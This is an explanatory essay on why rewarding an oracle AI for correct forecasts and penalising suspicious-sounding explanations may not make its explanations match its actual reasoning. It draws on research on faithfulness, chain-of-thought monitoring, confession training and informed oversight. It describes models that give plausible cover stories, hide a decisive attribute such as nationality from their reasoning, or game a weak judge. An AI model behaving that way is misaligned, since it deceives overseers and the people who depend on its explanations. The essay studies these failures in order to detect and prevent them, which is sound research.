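# Why rewarding accuracy and penalising suspicious explanations does not make an AI's explanations match its reasoning

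## An oracle that predicts and explains

One simple way to train an AI system to make predictions and explain them is to reward it when a prediction comes true and penalise it when a judge finds the explanation suspicious. Developers hope this will produce an accurate forecaster whose reasoning people can read. Researchers disagree about whether the training makes the reasoning readable, because an explanation can satisfy a judge without describing how the system reached its prediction.

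This version of the dispute comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers discuss work in progress. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes (2021) described a simplified version of an idea of Paul Christiano's, which the two had worked on together at OpenAI. The method searches for a body of knowledge that helps people make good predictions, then trains a model to imitate the predictions those people make. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied with several concerns. In one, he asked whether Barnes's proposal differed in any important way from a much simpler scheme, which would train an oracle to forecast the future and explain its forecasts, rewarding it for being right and penalising it for "explanations that sound fishy".

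Barnes replied that in Ngo's scheme there is "nothing that constrains the explanations to be the same as the actual reasoning", so the explanations may not predict how the oracle generalises. She added that in imitative generalisation, it matters that people have to use the knowledge to make predictions, and that the knowledge is judged by how well they predict.

Ngo raised the scheme as a question and did not defend it at length, but the question implies that rewarding accuracy and penalising suspicious explanations might achieve everything the more elaborate procedure does. Barnes wrote that this training leaves the oracle's explanation and reasoning free to differ, so somebody who reads the explanation and expects the oracle to act on it in a new situation may be wrong. She did not claim that the explanations will be false or the forecasts bad. People can argue about the training's incentives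 on paper, and experimenters can test how the oracle behaves in new situations.

### Oracles and their data

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an oracle as a system that only answers questions. Its appeal for safety is that it can affect the world only through the person who reads its answers. The idea is still in use, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives as a prominent example the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. This design, which closely resembles Ngo's oracle, has no goals of its own. One component generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions. The 2026 paper also recalls two old worries: a forecast can change the outcome it is about, and, as Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, isolating an oracle offers little protection if its aims conflict with those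 of its users. Asking for reasons is a natural response to the worry about aims, since a user who could see why an oracle gave an answer might notice a problem.

The oracle learns from D, a set of questions labelled with correct answers. People want it to answer the questions in another set, D* (Barnes writes D′), which has no labels and may differ from D in kind. Ngo found it helpful to think of D as the past and D* as the future. In the application Barnes cares about, D contains the questions people can answer, and D* contains the questions they would like a very knowledgeable model to answer for them.

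Ordinary machine learning avoids the difference between the two. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard practice, in which researchers shuffle one pool of data, train on one part and test on the rest. Training and test cases then come from the same source by the same process, and the test set is called independent and identically distributed, or IID. When D* comes from somewhere else, there is a distribution shift, and a good score on an IID test no longer guarantees much. It then matters how the model generalises, that is, how it behaves on inputs unlike those in its training data.

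### The husky on the grass

Barnes's own example makes the difficulty concrete, and it needs nothing more exotic than dogs. Suppose a model has to learn to name dog breeds from labelled photographs. Every husky in D happens to stand on snow. In D*, some of the huskies stand on grass. Two rules now fit the training photographs equally well:

- a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog;
- if the bottom half of the picture has a lot of white pixels, the dog is a husky.

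The rules give different answers for a husky standing on grass, and only the rule about the dog gives the right one. We cannot tell from D which rule the model has learned. Holding back a random tenth of D as a test set would not help, because the huskies in that tenth also stand on snow.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the same problem in a simpler setting, using pictures of stars and moons. A model could tell the two apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position, since stars and moons always appeared in different corners of the training pictures. All these rules pass an IID test. The simple network they trained had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters controlled for position. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the problem beyond toy examples, in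 fields including medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. One training procedure can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

If the data cannot choose between two rules, something else has to, and that is the prior: how much weight a rule carries before anyone checks how well it fits. Bayes' rule puts the division of labour in one line:

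P(rule | D) ∝ P(rule) × P(D | rule)

The last term is the fit to the data. When two rules fit D equally well, that term cancels, so the ratio of their final probabilities is the ratio of their priors. Even people who have never seen a husky give the white-pixel rule almost no prior weight, because they know that breed names refer to dogs and not to what lies under them. A neural network has no such knowledge built in, and Barnes argues that its architecture likely does not favour the sensible rule.

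A model that also explains its answers might label a photo of a husky on snow "husky" and add that the dog is large, fluffy and wolf-like. It earns the reward because the answer is correct, and no judge objects to such a sensible explanation. But the model may have produced the answer by counting white pixels. If so, the description of the dog is what Barnes calls the stated explanation, and the pixel count is the actual reasoning. The pixel count will also determine the model's answer when the photo is taken on grass.

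*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports a similar experiment, with the animals swapped. Researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They showed ten of its classifications, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw explanations, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, but the explanations had the effect one would hope for. They did so because a separate method, LIME, produced them by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around each photograph, so the snow showed up because the classifier depended on it. An explanation about muzzles and ears, written to satisfy a reader, would not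 have warned the students about the snow.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for this difference come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Either property can occur without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to produce its own. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and describe a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons.

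They also warn that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can supply labelled examples of faithful explanations to train on. Human judges measure plausibility. The penalty for fishiness in Ngo's scheme is therefore a penalty for implausibility, and it still has to be shown whether it also makes explanations more faithful.

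Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out and so will be wrong about the model somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers still measure faithfulness indirectly, because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. It adds that these measures rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions they support can vary with the task and the model. Two of these measures matter most here.

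### Counterfactual simulatability and the cue test

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets people predict the model's answers to other questions. They call this property counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Someone who reads this explanation should expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. To test an explanation, researchers collect altered questions like this one and have a simulator, which may be a person or another model, infer the model's answers from the explanation. They then put the same questions to the model and count how often the simulator was right, leaving out questions on which the explanation has no bearing.

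The score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. If a model says that all birds can fly and then answers "yes" when asked whether penguins can, its explanation is false but still predicts its answer correctly. The score isn't quite a measure of faithfulness either. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of the model's weights is perfectly faithful by definition, but useless to a person trying to predict the model's answers. Later versions of the test add a comparison, because an observer can often guess a good deal from the original answer alone. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants guess the model's follow-up answer once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation helped.

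The cue test checks only whether a model's explanation shows the influence of one added cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, use a multiple-choice question about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly picks the Mississippian. They then ask the question again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. If the model switches to Hohokam, the added line very probably caused the switch. A second model then reads the chain of thought, which the first model writes before its answer, and judges whether it conveys that the professor's opinion made the difference. Repeating the opinion is not enough. Chua and Evans leave out cases where the answer did not change. Since models sometimes change an answer after a trivial change of wording, they kept only cues that caused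 switches more often than such changes did.

The cue test is useful because the experimenter planted one cause of the answer and therefore knows it, but the test covers only that cause. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) use acknowledgement of the cue as their working measure. They say it does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a model can mention a cue that had no part in its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) found mere mention too lenient, because a chain of thought can name a user's preference once and then argue for it throughout without ever recording a decision to go along with it. They count only stated decisions, and they note that even a stated decision does not show that the written reasoning caused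 the answer.

### Answers nobody can check

Explanations are useful where people cannot check a model's answers. If people could check every answer, they would catch errors such as the mislabelled husky, and a gap between explanation and reasoning would matter little. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people value explanations mainly as a way to understand how a model generalises around a given input. In its example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease who differ only in age, and gives them different verdicts. A doctor who had read a faithful explanation of the first verdict would have known that age mattered, and could have predicted the second.

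Barnes has harder cases in mind. Developers can train a model only on questions that people are able to answer, she writes, but they want a model with superhuman knowledge to help with the rest. She adds in a footnote that people can also reward answers they merely recognise as good, or run an experiment to find out, though she doubts that this would cover everything a model might have learned. Where it does not, a model could propose plans that look good to its overseers but have serious consequences they fail to see. Answering another of Ngo's concerns in the same thread, she wrote that developers who could check any output would have to worry only about rare failures. Without that ability, the model might be giving misleading answers to every question they cannot check. On those questions, a reader has little to go on except the explanation. A reader who cannot recognise a husky on grass,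 and so needs the oracle's sentence about wolf-like dogs, will take that sentence as the reason to trust the label.

### Four replies to Ngo

One reply to Ngo's question is that the simple scheme can be enough. If the judge is good and the oracle has to explain many predictions, giving its real reasons may be the easiest way to avoid penalties.

Barnes replies that the reward depends only on the prediction and the text of the explanation, so any computation that produces an acceptable pair gets the full reward, whether or not the explanation matches the reasoning.

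Those who accept her objection can try scoring an explanation by how much it helps someone do a task, so that sounding good is not enough. Imitative generalisation gives the explanation to people and scores it by how well they predict the world with it. The alternative is to give it to an observer and score it by how well the observer predicts the model. In the husky example, "Look for a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" would help people label every photograph in D*, but would mislead them about an oracle that counts white pixels. "I count white pixels" would tell them exactly what that oracle will do, though it would be useless as a guide to dogs.

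## The case that accuracy rewards and penalties can be enough

Defending Ngo's scheme requires borrowing arguments that people made about other methods. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that a model has to write its reasoning down when a problem takes enough steps. Researchers at OpenAI argue that telling the truth is easier for a model than keeping up a lie. William Saunders proposed an overseer that learns from every explanation it receives, which is close to an argument about judges who compare many cases. The claim that the scheme takes few resources and does not reduce accuracy is a reconstruction, since no named person defends it in this form. Applying any of these arguments to Ngo's oracle is also a reconstruction.

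### Reasoning the oracle needs in order to answer

The scheme looks strongest if the oracle writes its explanation before its prediction, because it can then use the text as working.

Most language models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One pass through the layers allows many calculations side by side but only a limited number in sequence. To take more steps in sequence, the model has to write something down and read it back. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. They count its steps in elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and use the shallowest circuit of manageable size that computes the same function.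 For a Transformer with L layers, internal vectors of dimension D and a text of T tokens, they find:

opaque serial depth = O(L(log T + log D))

The bound on hidden depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a longer text adds little. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, where T is the length of the text, so doubling the text adds 20 steps. These are upper bounds, and they do not establish which forecasts are too hard for a single pass. They also depend on the model's design. If a model feeds its own internal vectors back to itself in place of words, and nobody can read those vectors, the bound grows in proportion to the number of hidden thoughts.

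In a single-author preprint, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) found the pattern this argument predicts. Three models became less accurate as problems needed more sequential steps if they answered without written reasoning. When they wrote their reasoning out, the number of steps hardly affected their accuracy. Writing it out raised their accuracy by between 54 and 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. On a set of programming problems, it raised the largest model's accuracy by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29.

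But a model can need the text even when the text isn't an honest account of its reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that solved complex reasoning tasks after writing only dots, since each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines a ceiling on the accuracy a model can reach without written reasoning, and shows that text which lifts a model above it must contain tokens that build on one another. Dots don't build on one another, so they should help only below the ceiling. However, the paper adds that even text that lifts a model above the ceiling does not have to be faithful or readable.

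Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect readable text anyway. Developers train models to imitate human writing and to produce text that looks good to people, so the words should keep roughly their ordinary meanings unless a stronger incentive overrides this. On that view, the suspicion penalty helps because it pushes the explanation towards ordinary language.

It may not help when the oracle has a shortcut. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained three models on three tasks with rewards that favoured something other than the task's real aim. The models learned to earn the reward, but their written reasoning still discussed the real aim. An accuracy reward on the husky photographs has the same flaw. Counting white pixels takes few sequential steps, so a classifier can do it in one pass without needing to mention it.

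The explanation would reflect the reasoning if the oracle needed the written steps to reach its prediction and used the words as a reader would. A hard forecast may meet the first condition, but the husky photograph does not.

### Causal self-talk

Developers can also build the dependence in, instead of relying on the problem being hard. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz did this at DeepMind in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), using an agent that moved around a simulated building.

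The starting point was a decoder, an added component that reads the agent's memory and reports in plain terms what the agent believes. A decoder shows that the memory contains certain information, but the agent may not be using it. Feeding the report back to the agent as an input does not solve this, because the agent's memory already holds everything in the report, so the agent can ignore the report without doing any worse.

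Their solution was to take the memory away. At points during training they reset the agent's memory to an earlier state, in these experiments always the start of the episode, and let it keep only its latest message to itself. The agent then had to rely on the message. They tried three training goals for the agent after a reset:

- earn as much reward as possible from there on (CST-RL);
- reconstruct the memory it had lost (CST-MR);
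- act as it would have acted without the reset (CST-PD).

The task, DaxDucks, took place in five rooms. The agent started each trial in the middle room, and each of the four outer rooms held an identical duck with a nonsense tag such as "dax" or "gavagai". An instruction gave the tag of the duck to collect. The agent had to enter a room and look at the duck to read its tag. The tags had only a one in ten chance of being reshuffled between trials, so a good agent remembered where each one was. The agent's messages reported those locations, and the researchers trained the messages using the true locations as the correct answers.

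To test whether the messages affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers inserted a false one that placed the wanted duck in a random room, then checked where the agent went. With the ordinary decoder, the message could not affect the agent's behaviour. Feeding the message back without memory resets made the agent follow it only slightly more often than chance. All three versions of causal self-talk made the agent follow it much more often when the message was a simple list of locations. When the message was a sentence, CST-RL worked best and CST-PD worked moderately well, while CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or had no useful effect.

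Without any interference, the ordinary decoder's messages had matched the agent's behaviour about as well as the self-talk messages did, so comparing messages with behaviour would not have revealed the difference between them. CST-RL is encouraging for the simple scheme in one respect. It needed no reward for honesty, because an agent without its memory did better by acting on an accurate message. But Roy and colleagues caution that writing a true message and earning reward were closely linked in DaxDucks and may not be elsewhere. They also leave open how well the method would work in situations that the messages were not trained for.

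Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) later applied a similar constraint to language models in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. Their model reads a question, writes out its reasoning, and then has to predict the answer from that text alone. Corrupting the text hurt these models more than it hurt matched models that could still see the question. Reasoning written by one model also helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, which suggests that it was not in a private code.

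Both methods make the behaviour depend on the text, but they do less to control how the model produces the text. A classifier could count white pixels, write "large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" because the count was high, and then derive "husky" from that description. The label would depend on the description, but the description would still be wrong for a husky on grass, where the count would be low. The explanation matches the whole of the reasoning only if the step that writes it also works the way the text implies.

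### When honesty is the easier policy

An oracle that gives false reasons must both make the prediction and invent an explanation for it. If training favours simpler solutions, it might produce an oracle that just reports how it made the prediction.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, for a method they developed at OpenAI. After a model answers, it writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions, and a judge rewards the confession only for honesty. Even if a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. Barak and colleagues expect the judge to meet this condition when a model has misbehaved, because the model can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible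 fault.

One test of the idea used a judge that was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, and the judge missed more of these failures in the answers as training went on. But the same judge became more accurate on the confessions, eventually reaching nearly 100%.

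A model that confesses a fault keeps the reward for its original answer, but Ngo's oracle loses reward for an honest explanation whenever the honest reason sounds suspicious. Write *h* for the chance that the judge objects to the true account and *c* for the chance that it objects to the best cover story. If the predictions stay the same, the true account earns more reward only when *h* is less than *c*. Almost any judge would object to the true account "I count white pixels", while hardly any would object to the cover story "it looks like a wolf".

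A defender can answer that the penalty might change the oracle's predictions. The oracle might stop using the pixel count and learn a rule it can describe accurately without being penalised. This is probably the best argument for the scheme, and it depends on whether training changes the oracle's reasoning more easily than its explanations.

The alternative to honesty may also be easier to produce than an elaborate lie. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an earlier answer through a separate computation, which may reconstruct a plausible story from the answer alone, without drawing on whatever drove the decision. A model can do this without planning to deceive. Barak and colleagues themselves found that models failed to confess honestly more often when they were genuinely confused than when the fault was intentional, and a classifier that has mistaken snow for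 a husky is confused in this sense.

There is evidence that models have some self-knowledge they can use in their explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations written by models from other families. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a similar advantage for models trained to describe their internal workings. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour. As its behaviour changed, its explanations changed to match, even though the training examples still described the old behaviour. This is what we would expect if reporting on itself is easier for a model than memorising a separate account.

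However, the trained models in these experiments learned from examples of correct explanations, which Ngo's scheme does not supply. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of training. Training 13-billion-parameter models on explanations built around their own predictions raised faithfulness scores by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 in three styles of explanation. Training on correct answers alone often raised scores by less than 0.01, or lowered them. This suggests that accuracy by itself contributes little, though the comparison doesn't test the full scheme because it had no penalty for suspicious explanations. On this argument, explanations would match reasoning if the true account were both easier to produce than a plausible guess and less likely to be penalised.

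### An overseer who learns from explanations

A judge who reads thousands of explanations can check whether they are consistent with each other, while a judge who reads one at a time can only check whether it sounds right. Suppose an oracle says that it recognises huskies by their build, then gives a different label to a dog of the same build on grass. The judge can detect the inconsistency by applying the oracle's stated rule to that dog, without knowing its breed.

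Saunders worked out incentives for an overseer with a memory. He was addressing Paul Christiano's informed oversight problem, which is how an overseer can evaluate an action when the agent knows more about it. Christiano had suggested rewarding the agent for the overseer's opinion of the action plus the informativeness of the agent's explanation. But a good explanation may reveal that the action is bad, so the agent does better to withhold it, or to choose actions because they can be explained well rather than because they are good.

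*Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (Saunders, May 2017) proposed two changes. The overseer judges each action using all earlier explanations, but before reading the new one. The overseer also rewards an explanation only for information that the overseer could not already have worked out.

Take an agent that writes stories and has found one it can copy. Say that a story which seems original earns one point and a new piece of information earns another. The incentives then run as follows:

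1. The agent submits the copied story. The overseer doesn't recognise it and awards a point.
2. If the agent stays silent it finishes with that point. If it explains the copying it gets a second, and it cannot lose the first.
3. The overseer now knows the trick. When the agent tries it again, the story earns nothing, and neither does the old explanation.
4. The agent has to find something else to do.

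Step 2 works only if the agent cares about the current episode alone. An agent that added up its points over ten episodes and had nothing better to offer could earn ten points by keeping quiet but only two by explaining. Saunders therefore makes each action a separate episode.

Step 3 requires an explanation that covers a whole class of actions, which Saunders calls "generalizable". If the agent says "I take plots from out-of-print novels and change the names", the overseer knows what to look for next time, whereas "I copied this story from that book" exposes only one theft. Saunders suggests that an overseer could also examine a trace of the agent's computation for signs associated with a deceptive strategy. The proposal further assumes that the overseer can tell real information from invention.

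He lists several weaknesses of the method. Each type of explanation earns a high reward only once, which makes explaining harder to train. An agent may be able to carry out a deception long before it can explain it, and nobody would detect the problem in the meantime. The method also does nothing about deceptions that no general explanation can capture.

Ngo's scheme has neither of Saunders's changes. Its judge subtracts reward after reading the explanation, which brings back the motive to withhold. Adding a memory would help only if the judge saw cases where the stated rule and the actual rule give different answers. A thousand pictures of huskies on snow include no such case. Experimenters can create such cases by editing inputs. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained on the results of such edits became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their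 answer. The paper also reports that no such training is known to have carried over to an entirely new setting. An overseer's comparisons may therefore improve explanations mainly for the kinds of case it has compared.

### A cheap scheme that leaves the predictor alone

The practical argument is that developers will use a method only if it adds little work and barely affects performance. Roy and colleagues make "minimally-interfering" one of their five requirements for an explanation system because they think developers are unlikely to adopt anything that disrupts performance. Ngo's scheme needs a judge and some extra text, but people don't have to label explanations as faithful or make the forecasts. Confession training has a similar advantage. Barak and colleagues say that its judge needs no correct labels, so developers could add confession training to all their ordinary reinforcement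 learning.

The results of Viteri and colleagues give an idea of how much a stronger constraint reduces accuracy. A model that had to answer from the text alone scored about three to four percentage points lower on average than one that could still see the question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 55.5%, though the constrained model did slightly better on two of the five tests.

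*Split Personality Training* (2026) goes furthest in protecting the main model. It trains an honest reporter in a small set of added weights and switches them off whenever the main model is working, so the reporter's training cannot affect the main model's answers. Because of this separation, the main model also never depends on what the reporter writes. The reporter can still be faithful if it has access to the reasoning behind an answer and its trainers can check its reports against known facts about the model. A judge who only looks for suspicious explanations does not check reports against such facts.

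## Why the reward leaves explanation and reasoning free to differ

Barnes's objection follows from how Ngo's scheme computes the reward. Ngo gave no formula, but his description suggests one. Suppose D contains n questions. For each question x, the correct answer is y, and the oracle returns a prediction ŷ and an explanation e. Its average reward is

R = (1/n) Σ [ a(ŷ, y) − λ s(x, ŷ, e) ]

where the sum runs over the n questions in D. The accuracy score a is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The suspicion score s is the judge's rating of the explanation, from 0 (nothing odd) to 1 (very fishy). The weight λ sets how much suspicion costs compared with a wrong answer.

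### Two oracles, one reward

Two oracles that give the same prediction and the same explanation for every question in D get the same accuracy and suspicion scores on each question. Their average rewards are equal, whatever the value of λ. The formula does not depend on how an oracle reached its output or on D*, so the two oracles could disagree on every question in D* and still earn the same reward.

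Several obvious improvements don't change this result. A cleverer judge may give different suspicion scores, but both oracles will still get the same ones. A judge who compares explanations across the whole of D, like Saunders's overseer, sees the same set from each oracle. If the oracles choose their words partly at random, their expected rewards are still equal as long as the probabilities match. To reward the two oracles differently, developers have to find a question on which their outputs differ, or make the reward depend on something besides the outputs.

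Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it by the number of ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions on data from elsewhere. Asking for explanations rules out some of those ways, because it excludes any oracle that cannot write acceptable text for its predictions. But it also leaves the explanations themselves underspecified, because the reward does not determine what the oracle will write about questions in D*. For example, an oracle that described every dog in D sensibly might write anything about the dogs in D*.

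Developers may also gain false confidence when two oracles give the same explanations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* observes that people often treat predictors as equivalent because they score equally well on data like the training data. Oracles that also give the same explanations will look even more alike.

### The husky case in numbers

To illustrate the husky example with made-up numbers, suppose D contains 1,000 photographs of huskies, all on snow, and D* contains another 1,000, half on snow and half on grass. Photographs of other breeds never show snow, and every oracle below labels them correctly, so they don't affect the comparison. The judge gives a description of the dog a suspicion score of 0.1 and a remark about white pixels a score of 0.9. The weight λ is 0.5.

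| Oracle | What it uses | What it writes | Reward on D | Accuracy on D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat and ears | "wolf-like dog" | 0.95 | 100% |
| B | snow | "wolf-like dog" | 0.95 | 50% |
| C | snow | "many white pixels" | 0.55 | 50% |

All three label every husky in D correctly, so each starts with an accuracy score of 1. A and B lose 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for suspicion, and C loses 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

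A and B earn the same reward, although B will mislabel half the huskies in D*. C will mislabel the same half, and yet it earns 0.4 less than B, even though anyone who reads C's explanations can predict the mistakes. The gap is 0.8λ, so a heavier penalty widens it. With λ at 1, B earns 0.9 and C earns 0.1. With no penalty, they would earn the same reward. The penalty therefore gives an oracle that relies on snow more reward for a false explanation than for a true one.

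The penalty does give C a reason to become A, but C gains just as much by changing only its text and becoming B.

The tie between A and B also assumes that the sensible rule works perfectly on the training photographs. Suppose it mislabels 50 of the 1,000, perhaps because some dogs are wet or half out of the frame. A's accuracy score then falls to 0.95 and its reward to 0.90. A still gets far more reward than C, but less than B. The reward now favours the snow rule with the false explanation, even though the sensible rule would do much better on D*.

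Oracle B has a real counterpart. In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a chat model to decide loan applications on a single attribute, such as nationality. The model came to rely entirely on that attribute but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning.

### Before the answer, after it, or in place of the question

The formula does not specify when the oracle writes its explanation. The timing determines whether the prediction can depend on the explanation, and whether it must.

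If the oracle predicts first and explains afterwards, the explanation comes too late to affect the prediction. The judge can still penalise a mismatch between the two, such as "husky" followed by "small dog with very short legs". Training may also connect them indirectly, because the same network produces both, and an update that improves its explanations may also change how it labels the next photograph. But the reward does not require this connection, and an oracle can earn the full reward by finding a good reason for whatever label it has already chosen.

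If the oracle explains first, it can use the text to choose its label. But it still has the photograph, so it can write "wolf-like dog", ignore those words and label the dog based on the snow. Experimenters can test for this by changing the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues added mistakes to a model's written reasoning, or paraphrased it, and checked whether its answers changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). With the huskies, an experimenter could replace "wolf-like dog" with "short-haired dog with floppy ears". An oracle that still answered "husky" would not be relying on the description.

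If the label did change, we would know that the description affected it, but not why the oracle wrote "wolf-like dog". *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* notes more generally that the process producing a written explanation is still a black box.

Developers can go further and make the text the only input to the prediction, as in causal self-talk after a memory reset. The oracle then works in two stages:

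e = g(x), then ŷ = f(e)

The writing stage, g, turns the photograph into text, and the labelling stage, f, turns the text into a label. Photographs with the same description must now get the same label, or at least the same probability of each label, so oracle B can no longer write "wolf-like dog" about every husky while labelling some of them as another breed. If it gives a husky on grass a different label, it must also describe that husky differently.

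But the writing stage still receives the whole photograph, so how it describes the dog can depend on whether there is snow. It might call a husky on snow "wolf-like" and a husky on grass "stocky and grey".

One remedy is to restrict what the writing stage can use. *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* favours making each piece of reasoning less dependent on its context, for instance by splitting a problem into parts. For the huskies, one copy of a model could describe a cut-out of the dog and another could label the dog from that description. Neither copy would receive the background, so neither could count its white pixels. However, whoever makes the cut-outs must already know that the background is the problem.

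Another remedy is to use one text for every photograph. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano described imitative generalisation as a search for a "reference manual" to give to people. The manual has to be the same for huskies on snow and huskies on grass, so its description of a dog cannot change to suit each photograph's background.

### What a missing guarantee means

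When oracles A and B give the same outputs on D, the reward does not favour either one. Which one training produces then depends on the network's prior, or inductive bias, which comes from things like its architecture, its earlier training and the procedure that adjusts its weights. The argument so far therefore does not show that training is likely to produce B.

The bias could favour A, because a network that has already learned a lot about dogs from other pictures may be able to use coats and ears easily. Asking for more detailed explanations could also help. If every explanation is just "wolf-like dog", B can attach the same phrase to every snowy photograph without examining the dog. If the judge expects each explanation to mention the dog's markings, ears and tail, B has to work those out anyway, and it might be simpler to use them for the label as well. But B could still describe the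 dog accurately and take the label from the snow.

Experiments with language models suggest that this kind of help has limits. Anthropic reported in 2025 that rewarding a model only for outcomes made its written reasoning substantially more faithful at first, but that its faithfulness score levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, both question-answering tests.

How much the missing guarantee matters also depends on the developer's standard. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for training methods that work even in the worst case. They try to construct a possible situation in which a method would fail, and if they find one, they look for a better method. By that standard, oracle B is enough to reject Ngo's scheme. A developer who only needs a method that usually works would want to know how often training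 produces an oracle like B, which the equation doesn't show.

### Breaking the tie

The most direct way to separate A from B is to include some of the shifted cases in training. If 100 of the 1,000 huskies in D stood on grass, B would mislabel them and its reward would fall from 0.95 to 0.85. The perfect version of A would still earn 0.95, and the version that mislabels 5% of the training photographs would earn 0.90, which is also more than B.

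But adding photographs on grass eliminates only the rules that fail on grass. If all the added huskies wore a harness, and no other dogs did, the rule "snow or a harness" would fit every photograph in D. Developers also need correct labels for the cases they add. These are easy to get for dogs, but if D is the past and D* is the future, nobody has the labels yet.

Tests of counterfactual simulatability do not need correct labels, and B would fail one if an experimenter replaced the snow in a photograph with grass. Hase and Potts (2026) use this kind of check in training, rewarding a model for reasoning that lets a simulator predict its answers to altered inputs. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), training on a related measure raised scores substantially, but the improvement carried over less well to other kinds of alteration.

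Developers could also examine the computation itself. Barnes considers a version of imitative generalisation in which the body of knowledge is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. The same tie appears there, because a note that calls the snow detector a "husky detector" does not make predictions on D any worse. But people can also judge whether the notes fit the way the parts connect. They could reject an arrangement as implausible if a high reading from a "snow detector" was enough to set off the "husky detector", with no contribution from the ears, tail or coat. This check would still require the note on the snow detector to be right.

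Christiano was working on a related idea when he spoke to Filan. A model's reports can be checked for consistency with each other. For instance, a model that reports barking should usually report a dog as well. Christiano thought that passing such checks was not enough, and neither was choosing the simplest or fastest way to translate a model's internal concepts into human ones. He was therefore developing training objectives that take account of why a model passes a check. In an extreme case, a single weight might explain why the model reports barking and dogs together, which would be better evidence than a complicated coincidence in the inputs. He said that none of the early versions of these objectives quite worked.

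### Answers people would give

Ngo's oracle can learn to forecast from events, whose outcomes don't depend on what people think, but the reward for its explanations depends on a person's opinion. Christiano had a related worry that any model that learns from people's answers may learn to give the answer people would give, even when it has the information to give a better one.

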